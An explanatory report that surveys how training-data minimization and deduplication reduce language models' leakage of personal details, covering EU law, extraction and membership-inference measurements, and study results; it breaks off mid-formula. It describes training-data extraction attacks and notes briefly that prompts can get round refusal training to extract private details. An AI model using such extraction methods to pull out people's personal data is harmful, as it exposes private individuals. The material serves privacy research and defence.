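# How Much Does Training-Data Minimization Reduce What AI Models Reveal About Individuals?

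## What does it mean to minimize training data, and how can a model reveal something about a person?

Data minimization means limiting the personal information in the text used to train a language model. Developers can leave documents out, drop repeated copies, delete or mask single details, or rewrite the text. Personal information is any detail about an identifiable person, from a diagnosis to a street name. Details that point to the person directly, such as a name, an email address or a phone number, are called identifiers. The idea of minimization comes from privacy law, but it is hard to apply to language models because developers want as much text as they can get, and a great deal of text is about people.

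### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs the model over existing text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error for each token, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training reduces this loss across the whole text.

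A phone number shows why this leads to memorization. Grammar and general knowledge help little in predicting its digits. If each digit is one token, a model that was not trained on the number gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten, which is a loss of about 2.3. A model that has retained the number might give each digit a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01. No general rule can lower the loss that much. Memorization here means that a model retains something specific to its training text that it could not have predicted from general patterns. In their research survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) similarly explain that removing identifiers helps because a model can lower its loss on rare text by memorizing it, which it cannot do if that text is absent from the training data.

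Training happens in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which uses general text. Fine-tuning follows, using smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as example conversations or a company's own documents. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In these later stages, developers can also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, here those for private details about people. Those details may still be in the model's weights afterwards, and a prompt that gets round the refusal can extract them.

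The order of the training stages matters for privacy. Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to forget text from early in training unless it appears again, so they retain more of the text from late in training. In one study of code-writing models, material memorized during fine-tuning mostly survived later reinforcement learning. A customer file is therefore a greater privacy risk in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data.

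### Why web text carries personal information

Much of the pretraining text comes from web scraping. According to draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a crawler can start from a short list of addresses, follow every link it finds, and end up covering a large portion of the internet (*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, 2026). Along the way, it collects data from public registers, news sites, social media, forums and personal blogs. The developer may have only a limited idea of whose details the crawler has collected.

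King and Saade (2026) conclude in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), that at this volume personal information gets into the training set unless developers work to keep it out. Researchers have found US Social Security numbers and data from breaches in some training sets. A lot of the rest is material that people posted and forgot. King and Saade's example is MegaFace, a set of face photographs taken partly from decades-old albums on the photo site Flickr. In 2019 reporters traced pictures of young children in MegaFace to the people who had posted them, many of them the parents, and none had known the pictures were in it. Six large US developers also train on their customers' chats by default.

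### Three routes by which a detail comes out

Suppose a village choir's web page names its treasurer, Marta Oduya, and gives her mobile number. (The choir and treasurer are invented.) A stranger asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot's answer can contain something true about her for three different reasons.

The model may reproduce text from its training data. In that case, the choir page was in the data, the weights retain the number, and the model outputs it when the stranger asks. This can happen even though the model contains no record with Oduya's name on it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract it.

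The model may also infer the detail from clues. If Oduya complains on a forum about a certain tram line and mentions a school reunion, a model may work out her town and age even though no document stated them. It can't infer her phone number this way, because no clue implies the digits.

The chatbot may instead read the detail while answering, either in a search result that includes the choir page or in a members' list the user has uploaded. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, gives this as one reason why personal information in an answer does not prove memorization. Another reason is that models make things up, and an invented number that looks like Oduya's discloses nothing.

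Data minimization directly affects only recall. If a developer removes the choir page from the training set, a search tool will still find it on the web, and the model will still reason from clues about as well as before. How much minimization reduces what models reveal is therefore mostly a question about recall, and researchers need tests that isolate it. In extraction, they try to get a model to output memorized training text or facts. They also plant invented secrets, called canaries, in the training data to see whether the model learns them. Since a canary exists nowhere else, the model can produce it only through recall. Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to judge from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data.

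### What developers can do to the data

Before or during training, a developer can do any of the following with the choir page.

- Leave the page out. A filter can drop every page with contact details, or a rule can skip whole categories of site. The concert dates and everything else on the page go too.
- Keep one copy. If local directories have copied the page, deduplication removes the repeats. Oduya's number stays in the training data, once.
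- Delete the number. Scrubbing means detecting identifiers and deleting them or putting placeholders in their place, while keeping the rest of the text.
- Mask the number from the loss. With loss masking the digits stay in the text that the model processes, but the training software skips them when it computes the loss, so nothing pushes the model to predict them.
- Rewrite the page. Another language model can produce a version that keeps the choir and its concerts and drops the treasurer, or gives her an invented name and number.

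Scrubbing and masking work only if a filter first detects the number. The filter's detection rate is the share of personal details it finds, and any it misses remain in the training data. Deduplication doesn't need to recognize anything as personal, but it has no effect on a detail that appears only once. Adding other training text without adding copies of Oduya's number may also make the model memorize the number less well, an effect called dilution.

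Two other techniques leave the training text unchanged. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training example can change the trained model. In the standard definition, adding or removing one example may change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. Xiong and colleagues find that strict limits often reduce performance and that the method requires a lot of extra computation, which has kept it from wide use in large models. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. It can take far less computation than retraining from scratch, but it doesn't formally guarantee that the memorized text is gone.

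### The principle in European law

The word "minimization" comes from Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which they are used. The permitted amount depends on that purpose, with no fixed limit. This works well for a shop that needs a delivery address, but much less well for a general-purpose model, which is meant to handle nearly anything. King and Saade consider current ways of building such models incompatible with minimization. Under the EDPB's less strict draft guidelines, minimization does not forbid training on large volumes of data, but developers must assess before scraping which personal data the model does not need.

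Minimization matters in two ways in the EDPB's 2024 opinion, which the Irish regulator had requested. First, it affects whether developers can rely on "legitimate interest", the usual legal ground for training without people's consent, which requires the processing to be necessary. The EDPB reasons that using personal data is not necessary if a developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves none, and that regulators should look closely at the amount used. Second, minimization affects whether the finished model counts as anonymous. Regulators will treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out, whether by direct extraction from the model or through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. Developers have a strong incentive to show this, since the GDPR would not apply to running a model that processes no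 personal data. Source selection, filtering and output controls all count as evidence, though the EDPB notes that output controls may be ineffective against someone with direct access to the model.

The draft guidelines of July 2026 are more practical. Before collection, developers should consider synthetic data, define precise criteria, and exclude sites that by their nature hold sensitive details or whose operators clearly oppose scraping. During collection, they should run pattern filters for details with a fixed format, and the EDPB gives telephone numbers as an example. Afterwards, they should anonymize or pseudonymize what remains where feasible. The draft also lists placeholders and deduplication as additional safeguards. A pattern filter would probably catch Oduya's number, but it would miss a sentence about her illness, which has no fixed format. The EDPB took comments on the draft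 until 30 October 2026, and the law firm Reed Smith expected no final version before the end of the year.

Lawmakers may change the GDPR itself. *Digital rulebook* (2026), a Council of the EU press release of 21 October, announced the member states' negotiating position on a package of amendments. A new article would state expressly that developers may process personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The governments also want to keep the existing definition of personal data and maintain "appropriate safeguards" around AI training (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). None of this is law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. The amendment would make the legal ground for training more secure. How much personal data a developer needs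 is a separate question, and legitimate interest already includes a necessity test.

### Should the law require removal?

King and Saade want policymakers to require developers to remove specified types of personal information from scraped public data, even where no privacy statute covers it, and to ask users to opt in before their chats become training data. They argue for this largely because later remedies are weak. The only certain way to remove something from a trained model is to retrain it without the data. Blocking outputs is fairly easy for Social Security numbers but hard for anything that depends on context, such as mental health, and to maintain the block, a developer has to keep the information it wants to suppress. King and Saade also acknowledge that a model may still predict a removed detail from other data.

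Stout thinks this kind of rule wrongly treats the model as a database of people's records. He defines memorization narrowly, as word-for-word or nearly word-for-word reproduction of training text. He notes that this happened in about 1–4% of test cases in recent evaluations of leading models, mostly with text that appears many times. A model is unlikely to reveal a private person's details if they were posted only once. US privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosure and misuse, and Stout would keep it that way. He thinks rules that treat model weights as stored personal data would deter useful systems in order to prevent marginal harms. He does not object to work on the data itself. He credits curation and deduplication with reducing memorization and says California's minimization rule encourages both.

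The two briefs address partly different questions. Half of King and Saade's complaint is that developers train on personal information at all, an issue Stout sets aside. Leakage rates cannot settle it, because the parents on Flickr had a grievance whether or not any system ever reproduced a photograph. On the other half, whether models leak personal information, Stout's percentages are less reassuring than they look. The tests behind them use ordinary text and, as he says, do not directly show whether someone can extract sensitive personal details.

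They also contradict each other about which text models memorize. King and Saade write that models are more likely to memorize uncommon, hard-to-predict ("high-entropy") text. Stout writes that they disproportionately memorize predictable, low-entropy text, and he includes phone numbers in that class. But the digits of a phone number are hard to predict, even after a predictable phrase like "call me on". The survey by Xiong and colleagues suggests that repetition explains much of what models memorize, since they seldom memorize sequences with few copies in the training data, and the rate of memorization rises faster than the number of copies. If that holds for phone numbers, Oduya's risk depends heavily on how many other sites have copied the choir's page.

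## How is leakage of personal details measured, and how much do models leak?

Stout's 1–4% figure doesn't measure how often a model reproduces an email address or a phone number. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues first demonstrated this kind of leak on a large language model in 2021, when they extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only ordinary queries. Later teams' estimates of the rate for email addresses range from about 1% to about 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they measured it.

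### Completing a passage from its true beginning

The most common test uses a document that researchers know was in the training data. They split a passage in two, give the model the first part (the prefix), and check whether its continuation matches the second part exactly. For Marta Oduya, the invented choir treasurer, the prefix would be the words just before her number on the choir's page. The software usually picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). The same prefix then always produces the same output, so one run is enough to give a yes-or-no result.

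The test is easy to run and repeat, but it gives the tester the preceding text, which a stranger rarely has. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, point out that anyone who has found the text leading up to an address can read on to get it. A stranger is more likely to start from a name. They therefore distinguish memorization, which they define as continuing a training passage correctly, from association, which is linking a detail to its owner. They tested both on 3,238 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a collection of emails that a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, completed 7.6% of the addresses when given the 100 tokens before each one. It produced one of the 3,238 when given only the owner's name in a plain question.

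Greedy decoding also misses text that the model has retained. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model's most likely token matched the training text for 36 tokens. The next correct token was only the second most likely, so the greedy output diverged from the training text and never returned to it. Sampling each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation. That would take about six attempts on average, yet the standard greedy test would record the passage as not memorized.

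In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri propose a finer score for such cases. They count the tokens in the true continuation that are not the model's first choice when it is given all the true text before them. A ten-token continuation with one such token scores 1. The standard test would record it as a failure, even though someone who can correct that one token may get the rest.

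### The probability of a hit over many attempts

Most chatbots sample their tokens at random, so a user who asks the same question many times can get different answers. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability p that a detail appears in one attempt. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model outputs Oduya's number in 1% of attempts, the chance that 100 attempts all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 attempts. A greedy test would give the same answer all 100 times, whether or not that answer contained the number.

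Instead of running those attempts, researchers can feed the model the true text and multiply the probabilities it gives to each correct token. If each of ten digits gets a probability of 0.99, the whole number has a probability of about 90%. If each digit gets a probability of one in ten, as in random guessing, the whole number has a probability of one in ten billion. A yes-or-no test doesn't show where a model falls between these extremes.

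Whether a low extraction probability is worrying depends on the detail. Hayes and colleagues note that people can often check a sensitive string by other means. Anyone can check a phone number, for example, by dialing it. If only one of 100 candidate numbers is right, someone who can check them all will find it, but someone who can't learns little from the list. Hayes and colleagues set no general threshold, but they suggest that a developer could estimate how many queries an attacker can make and ensure that extraction takes more.

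### Generating freely and searching the output

In another approach, researchers have the model produce a large amount of text without a prefix, then search that text for strings that also occur in the training data. This comes closest to measuring what a model might disclose by accident.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in 32 languages from mGPT, a family of multilingual models. The prompts asked for contact details without naming anyone, and 20,000 outputs were collected for each type of detail in each language. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, in each case about 0.3% of what it generated. The output included many generic email addresses, such as those beginning with "info@", which don't expose any individual.

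The same model had not completed any of these real details from a prefix. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the completions did not come from stable memorization. It also shows that free generation can establish little about a particular person. If Oduya's number is missing from 20,000 outputs, the model may not have retained it, or the request may not have prompted the model to produce it. Researchers also need searchable training data to use this method, and most developers of leading models don't publish theirs.

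### Canaries

Researchers often don't know how many times a real personal detail appears in the training data or how easy it is to guess. They know both for a canary, because they choose the secret at random and decide how often to plant it in the data.

The method goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which also tested whether it reflected real leakage, using small models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent Social Security numbers, credit card numbers or similar secrets. The models had memorized three of these secrets, none of which had been planted. A more recent version, *Hubble* (2025), inserts whole invented biographies into pretraining text.

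A canary test needs control over the training data, so outsiders can't run one on a finished commercial model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cautions that invented secrets show trends and comparisons, not how large the risk to real private records is. A random code may be a reasonable stand-in for a Social Security number, but it is a worse one for the fact that somebody has diabetes, which a text can express in dozens of ways.

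### Membership inference

Membership inference methods give each text a score, often based on how confidently the model predicts it. Researchers usually report the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

Luo and colleagues applied eight such methods to about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, and nearly all results fell between 0.5 and 0.6. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen passages, the methods correctly flagged only 1.3–1.7% of the passages the largest model had trained on.

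This could mean that the model retained little about those passages, or that the methods are too crude to detect what it did retain. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers overrate word-for-word copying as a privacy threat, favours the first explanation, on the grounds that developers train on very large, varied datasets and go over each text only a few times. Even a method that worked would show only that a passage was in the training data. That can itself reveal something private if the data are, say, a clinic's patient letters, but it does not extract details such as phone numbers from the model.

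### Two results that seem to disagree

The two most relevant recent studies both use the completion test but reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) call the copying of personal information "rampant". Luo and colleagues think earlier work has substantially overestimated the risk.

Subramani and colleagues ran pattern filters over the Pile, a public collection of text used to train the open Pythia models. They checked a sample of the detections by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify a device on a network). They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail. Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6% of the details exactly, and Pythia-160M, which has 160 million, completed 2.7%.

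The 13.6% average combines very different rates for different kinds of detail. Based on the published percentages, Pythia-6.9B completed 42 of 214 email addresses (19.6%), 18 of 127 IP addresses (14.2%) and 6 of 142 phone numbers (about 4%). The phone number sample is so small that one more or one fewer hit would noticeably change the rate. The researchers also spread their sample across kinds of detail and sources, although they estimate that the Pile holds about 12.6 million email addresses and only about 300,000 phone numbers. The average is therefore not the share of all such details in the Pile that the model can complete.

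Luo and colleagues looked for web passages in which a name, an email address and a phone number occur together, and gave the mGPT models the 100 tokens before each detail. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, compared with 0.23% and 0.03% for the smallest, which has 560 million weights. They then examined how many of these correct completions required memorization.

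### Guessable addresses and the overlap formula

A model can often work out an email address from the owner's name, because so many addresses follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name. To separate such cases, Luo and colleagues measure how much of the detail the prompt already contains. For a detail s and a prompt p, the overlap is

c(s, p) = (length of the longest string of characters found in both s and p) / (length of s)

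after converting everything to lower case and removing spaces and punctuation. The result runs from 0, when the two share nothing, to 1, when the prompt contains the entire detail. For an email address they compute it separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two in proportion to their length.

Suppose Oduya's address is marta.oduya@postbox.example, and the passage before it contains her full name but nothing like "postbox". All ten letters of "martaoduya" are in the prompt, so the first part scores 1. Only single letters of the seven in "postbox" match the prompt, so it scores 1/7. The weighted average is (10 + 1)/17, or about 0.65. If her address were mo1974@postbox.example, each part would share one character with the prompt, and the overlap would be 2/13, or about 0.15. A model could guess the first address without having processed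 the choir's page, but it would need to have memorized the second or be very lucky.

The largest model's email hits had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for its misses. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Phone numbers followed the same pattern. In many phone hits, the page already contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two. Half of all phone hits were in French, where such near-duplicates were common. There were a few exceptions, such as an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20.

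Luo and colleagues also ran the test on 16,826 cases that were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as the cases it had trained on. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because the model can't have memorized addresses that weren't in its training data.

The overlap filter discards guessable addresses even if the model also memorized them, so the remaining rate is a lower bound on memorization. The distinction between guessing and memorizing still matters a good deal for data minimization. Deleting the choir's page from the training data would stop a model from memorizing mo1974, but it would do almost nothing to stop a guess based on Oduya's name.

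### How far the two can be reconciled

Email addresses allow the closest comparison, since several teams have tested them with the same basic method.

| Study | Model | Addresses tested | Completed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 214 from across the Pile | 19.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 3,238 from the Enron emails in the Pile | 7.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | Enron emails in the Pile | 0.95% |
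| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B | web pages in 32 languages | 1.08% |

Differences in the models and training data seem to explain little of this gap. The larger mGPT models do divide their capacity among 61 languages, while the Pile is mostly English. But Luo and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-J-6B, which is close to Pythia-6.9B in size and was also trained on the Pile. It completed only 0.95% of the Enron addresses.

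The length of the context can't explain the gap either. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo's rate rose from 5.5% with a 50-token prefix to 8.8% with a 200-token prefix. Luo and colleagues used slightly more text than Subramani and colleagues, which should have raised the rate they measured. Within each study, models reveal phone numbers less often than email addresses, but the gap is just as wide for email addresses alone.

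That leaves the choice of addresses and the scoring. The Pile includes research papers, software forums and web pages, where the same contact address may recur many times, and repeated text is easier to memorize. An address from one employee's private correspondence is less likely to recur. Small choices in the set-up also matter more than one would expect. Huang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used Enron emails, yet the smaller model, tested by Huang and colleagues, scored eight times as high. Huang and colleagues kept only addresses whose domain occurred at least three times, and they let the model generate 100 tokens. Luo and colleagues stopped after 15, which could cut off a long address.

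Subramani and colleagues did not control for guessing. GPT-Neo completed 246 addresses when given 100 tokens of context, but only 36 of them, or 1.1% of all the addresses tested, did not follow a standard name pattern. If the same share of Pythia-6.9B's 42 email hits were unguessable, that would be about six, or 3% of the addresses tested on that model. This estimate is rough because the Pile's addresses are more varied than Enron's, but it suggests that the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures imply. Given the exact preceding text, models of this size and generation probably complete a low single-digit percentage of unguessable email addresses.

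Larger models can leak much more. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model with 671 billion weights, on 200 real Enron email addresses, excluding those that followed common name patterns. Given the owners' names, the model recalled 15.5% of the real addresses and none of the invented ones used as a control. They sampled ten answers to each of five wordings, which gives a model more chances than a single greedy attempt. But GPT-Neo produced only two unguessable addresses out of 3,238, even when Huang and colleagues gave it both the name and the domain. The near-zero rates that Luo and colleagues found therefore don't show that a model fifty times the size of theirs would leak as little.

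### What a sound claim of memorization requires

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes comparison with unseen controls a general rule. Producing a string from the training data is evidence of memorization only if the model gives that string a higher probability than comparable strings it never trained on. In the paper's example, a model told to repeat a passage has a high success rate on training text, but the rate is just as high on new text, so success isn't evidence of memorization. A prompt that already contains most of an email address has a milder form of the same flaw.

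Their more realistic experiment used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training period and 5,000 from articles dated afterwards, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it reproduced the next ten. It did so for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. When the continuation was 50 tokens long, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. Ordinary prediction therefore matters more for short continuations, and personal details are short. However, the 24% applies to encyclopedia prose, and random digits are much harder to predict, so the right control for a phone number is an unseen phone number from the same sort of page.

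To judge a single string, they compare its score with those of N controls and compute

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If Oduya's number outscores all 999 comparable unseen numbers, the result is 1/1000. A number the model never saw would score that high at most once in a thousand such tests, provided the controls are comparable. A high result does not show that the model retained nothing, because the model may hold the detail in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out.

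By this standard, Subramani and colleagues measured how often models reproduce personal details but did not establish how much of that is memorization. The unseen cases in Luo and colleagues' study are a version of the required comparison, and they are a good reason not to claim that high-overlap hits were memorized. The model may still have memorized those addresses, however.

Cooper and colleagues also consider effort, counting a memorized string as extractable only if the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. In their test of Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book passed the comparison with unseen text, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some passages were so unlikely that producing them at a thousand attempts a second would take several times the age of the universe. A regulator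 asking whether a model contains personal data might care about the 68.5% figure, while Oduya has more reason to care about the 12.3%.

### Near-copies and answers in chat

Tests for exact matches can also overstate or understate what people will learn from a model. They understate it when the model rewords its training text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter that stopped models from outputting runs of tokens found in their training data. The models produced close variants instead, with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". The researchers also counted near-copies in unfiltered output, using a standard score for how many word sequences two texts share, and found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching had. They warn that this looser measure probably includes some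 passages that a human reader would not call copies.

How much an inexact match reveals depends on the detail. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches somebody else, whereas a reworded diagnosis discloses as much as the original. Partial matches are harder to interpret. Subramani and colleagues found that models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code can narrow down where someone lives. But a page about a village choir may well name the village, and a model could then guess the area code without having memorized it.

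Exact matching can also overstate the leakage users would encounter. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, Sander and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented biographies, trained them further to follow instructions, and then tried to extract the personal details in several ways. Better word-for-word memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage in chat. A model may be able to continue a biography from its opening lines but fail to answer a direct question about the person, much as GPT-Neo could complete addresses that it could not connect to a name. Leakage in chat depended more on how well a model could use what it had learned, and a smaller model that was better at this could leak more than a larger one. Some attributes were also easier to extract than others, so a test that covers only email addresses may poorly predict leakage of birthdays or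 employers.

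## How much does removing duplicates help?

Web text contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found the same 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a public collection of web pages whose makers had already removed some duplicates. If models mostly memorize repeated text, removing the duplicates should reduce what they can reproduce. In early tests, it reduced the reproduction of long passages by a factor of ten or more. There is much less evidence for phone numbers and email addresses, and it is less encouraging.

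### How software finds the repeats

Comparing every passage in a web-sized dataset with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, which sorts the text so that repeated passages end up next to each other. The software joins all the documents into one long string, then lists every suffix (the text from a given position to the end) in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Because "ana" occurs twice in the word, the two suffixes that begin with it are neighbours in the list. The software can therefore find repeats by going down the list once and comparing each entry with the next. To save memory, it stores the starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3) rather than the suffixes themselves.

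When two neighbours share a passage of at least 50 tokens, the software deletes it from one of the documents. Deleting matches of fewer than ten tokens would ruin the text, because such matches are common in ordinary writing. Lee and colleagues checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to be safe.

This method can miss pages that differ by only a few words. They used MinHash for those pages, which estimates how similar two whole documents are. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. To avoid computing s for every pair, the software uses a hash function to turn each run into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same run. It keeps the smallest number for each document. The probability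 that two documents have the same smallest number is s.

Lee and colleagues did this with 9,000 hash functions in 450 groups of 20. Two documents were a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − s^20)^450.

Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.5% chance of being flagged as a possible match. The chance drops to about 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6, so the cut-off is fairly sharp. A slower comparison then checks each possible match.

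Exact matching removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. MinHash removed 3.0% and 13.6% of the documents. Much of what MinHash caught in C4 was computer-generated text that was identical except for names, places and dates. Removing such text could protect people unevenly. If a directory gives every choir treasurer a page that differs only in the name and number, MinHash may delete all but one of the pages, which would remove most of the treasurers' details but do nothing for the treasurer whose page remains.

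### Long passages

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.93% of the tokens from the first model belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 10 to 14 times lower with deduplication, at 0.19% with MinHash and 0.14% with exact matching. After a second pass, it was six to nine times lower with deduplication.

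Deduplication did not make the models worse. Perplexity, the usual measure, is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, exact deduplication lowered it by almost three points, even though the deduplicated model had trained on less text. The deduplicated models did worse only on test passages that also had duplicates in the original training data, where the model trained on that data could draw on what it had memorized. Deduplication took negligible computation compared with training. Lee and colleagues mention two possible drawbacks that they did not test. Some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, rely on memorization. Deleting repeated passages may also remove the attribution from a widely quoted text.

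In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data came out, on average, about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The models they used had 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and the training data was searchable. They counted how often each 100-character passage occurred in the data, had the models generate text without a prompt, and counted how often the same passage came out.

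If the rate is proportional to d^k, where d is the number of copies, then ten copies give 10^k times the rate of one copy. Setting 10^k = 1,000 gives k = 3, so the rate rises with the cube of the number of copies. If a model output each passage in proportion to its number of copies, k would be 1.

Under this fit, cutting ten copies of a passage to one makes it 1,000 times rarer in the output. Cutting ten to three makes it (10/3)^3, or about 37, times rarer. That is still a large improvement, but the passage appears 27 times as often as it would with one copy. Missing a couple of copies during deduplication therefore loses much of the possible benefit.

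The cubic relationship is only a rough summary, because it comes from an average over passages and the rates at the low end are so small that they are hard to measure. It also describes text that the model produces unprompted. Someone who already has the words before a phone number has a much better chance of getting the model to produce the number.

Doubling the number of passes over the data also roughly tripled the rate at which the 117-million-weight model reproduced passages, at every level of duplication. A developer who removes all the repeats from a small fine-tuning set and then trains on it several times therefore reintroduces some of the repetition.

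Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original C4 and one on C4 with exact repeats removed. A million outputs from the first model contained 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from the training data, while a million from the second contained 68,090, about 21 times fewer. This supports the earlier tenfold result but is not independent of it, because both come from the same pair of models.

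### Membership inference after deduplication

Repetition also makes it easier to tell that a passage was in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three methods for telling which passages generated by a model with 345 million weights were copied from the training data and which were new. For heavily repeated passages, the best method scored as high as 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. For passages that occurred once, all three scored close to chance.

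That average includes a minority of passages that were more exposed. When set to wrongly flag only one new passage in a thousand, the best method still caught about 10% of the copied passages that had occurred once. Random guessing would have caught 0.1%. Deduplication made two of the three methods much weaker, lowering their scores from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The score of the third, which compares the model's confidence with that of a second model, barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few passages a deduplicated model still copies may be unusual and therefore easier to recognize.

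They also point out that deduplication is still needed with differential privacy, because ten copies of the choir's page count as ten examples and their combined effect can be large.

### Why a phone number can survive

The exact method can miss repeated phone numbers and email addresses because it removes only repeats of at least 50 tokens, and these are much shorter. If a local directory copies the choir's whole page, the software will find the copy. But when a newsletter, a concert programme and a parish website each print Marta Oduya's number in a sentence of their own, the pages share only her name and number, so all three stay in the data.

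The 21-fold reduction doesn't cover this case. Kandpal and colleagues chose 400-character passages for that test to avoid looking for anything shorter than the 50-token threshold. Lee and colleagues counted copied passages of 50 tokens or more, and did not count phone numbers separately from other text, such as advertising slogans.

Lowering the threshold to the length of a phone number would delete ordinary phrases throughout the dataset. A developer can instead look for repeats of one kind of detail. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tried this on 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 different email addresses, one of which occurred 879 times. They made one version of the dataset by removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses and keeping the message text. They made another by keeping the first occurrence of each address and replacing every later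 one with an invented address. They fine-tuned a model on each version, prompted it with 16,000 snippets of ordinary web text, and searched the output for real addresses.

Removing the headers cut the number of leaked addresses by 69% but raised perplexity by 24%. Replacing the repeats cut the number of leaked addresses by 81% and raised perplexity by 6%. Targeting the detail itself can therefore reduce leakage in fine-tuning, and replacement raises perplexity less than deletion, probably because it leaves the format of the emails intact. However, the researchers counted only addresses in the form of first name, dot, last name, which are the easiest to guess. An invented address can also belong to a real person. Like scrubbing, the method depends on how much the filter detects.

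### Near-copies

Even for longer text, removing exact repeats leaves many passages that are almost the same. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies add to memorization. They generated canaries of 100 tokens and hid each one in a public-domain book, together with nine altered versions. They then trained existing models further on the books for one pass and used membership inference to measure how strongly each model had memorized the original canary. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies.

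This gives each near-copy a value ρ, the fraction of an exact copy that it is worth:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1),

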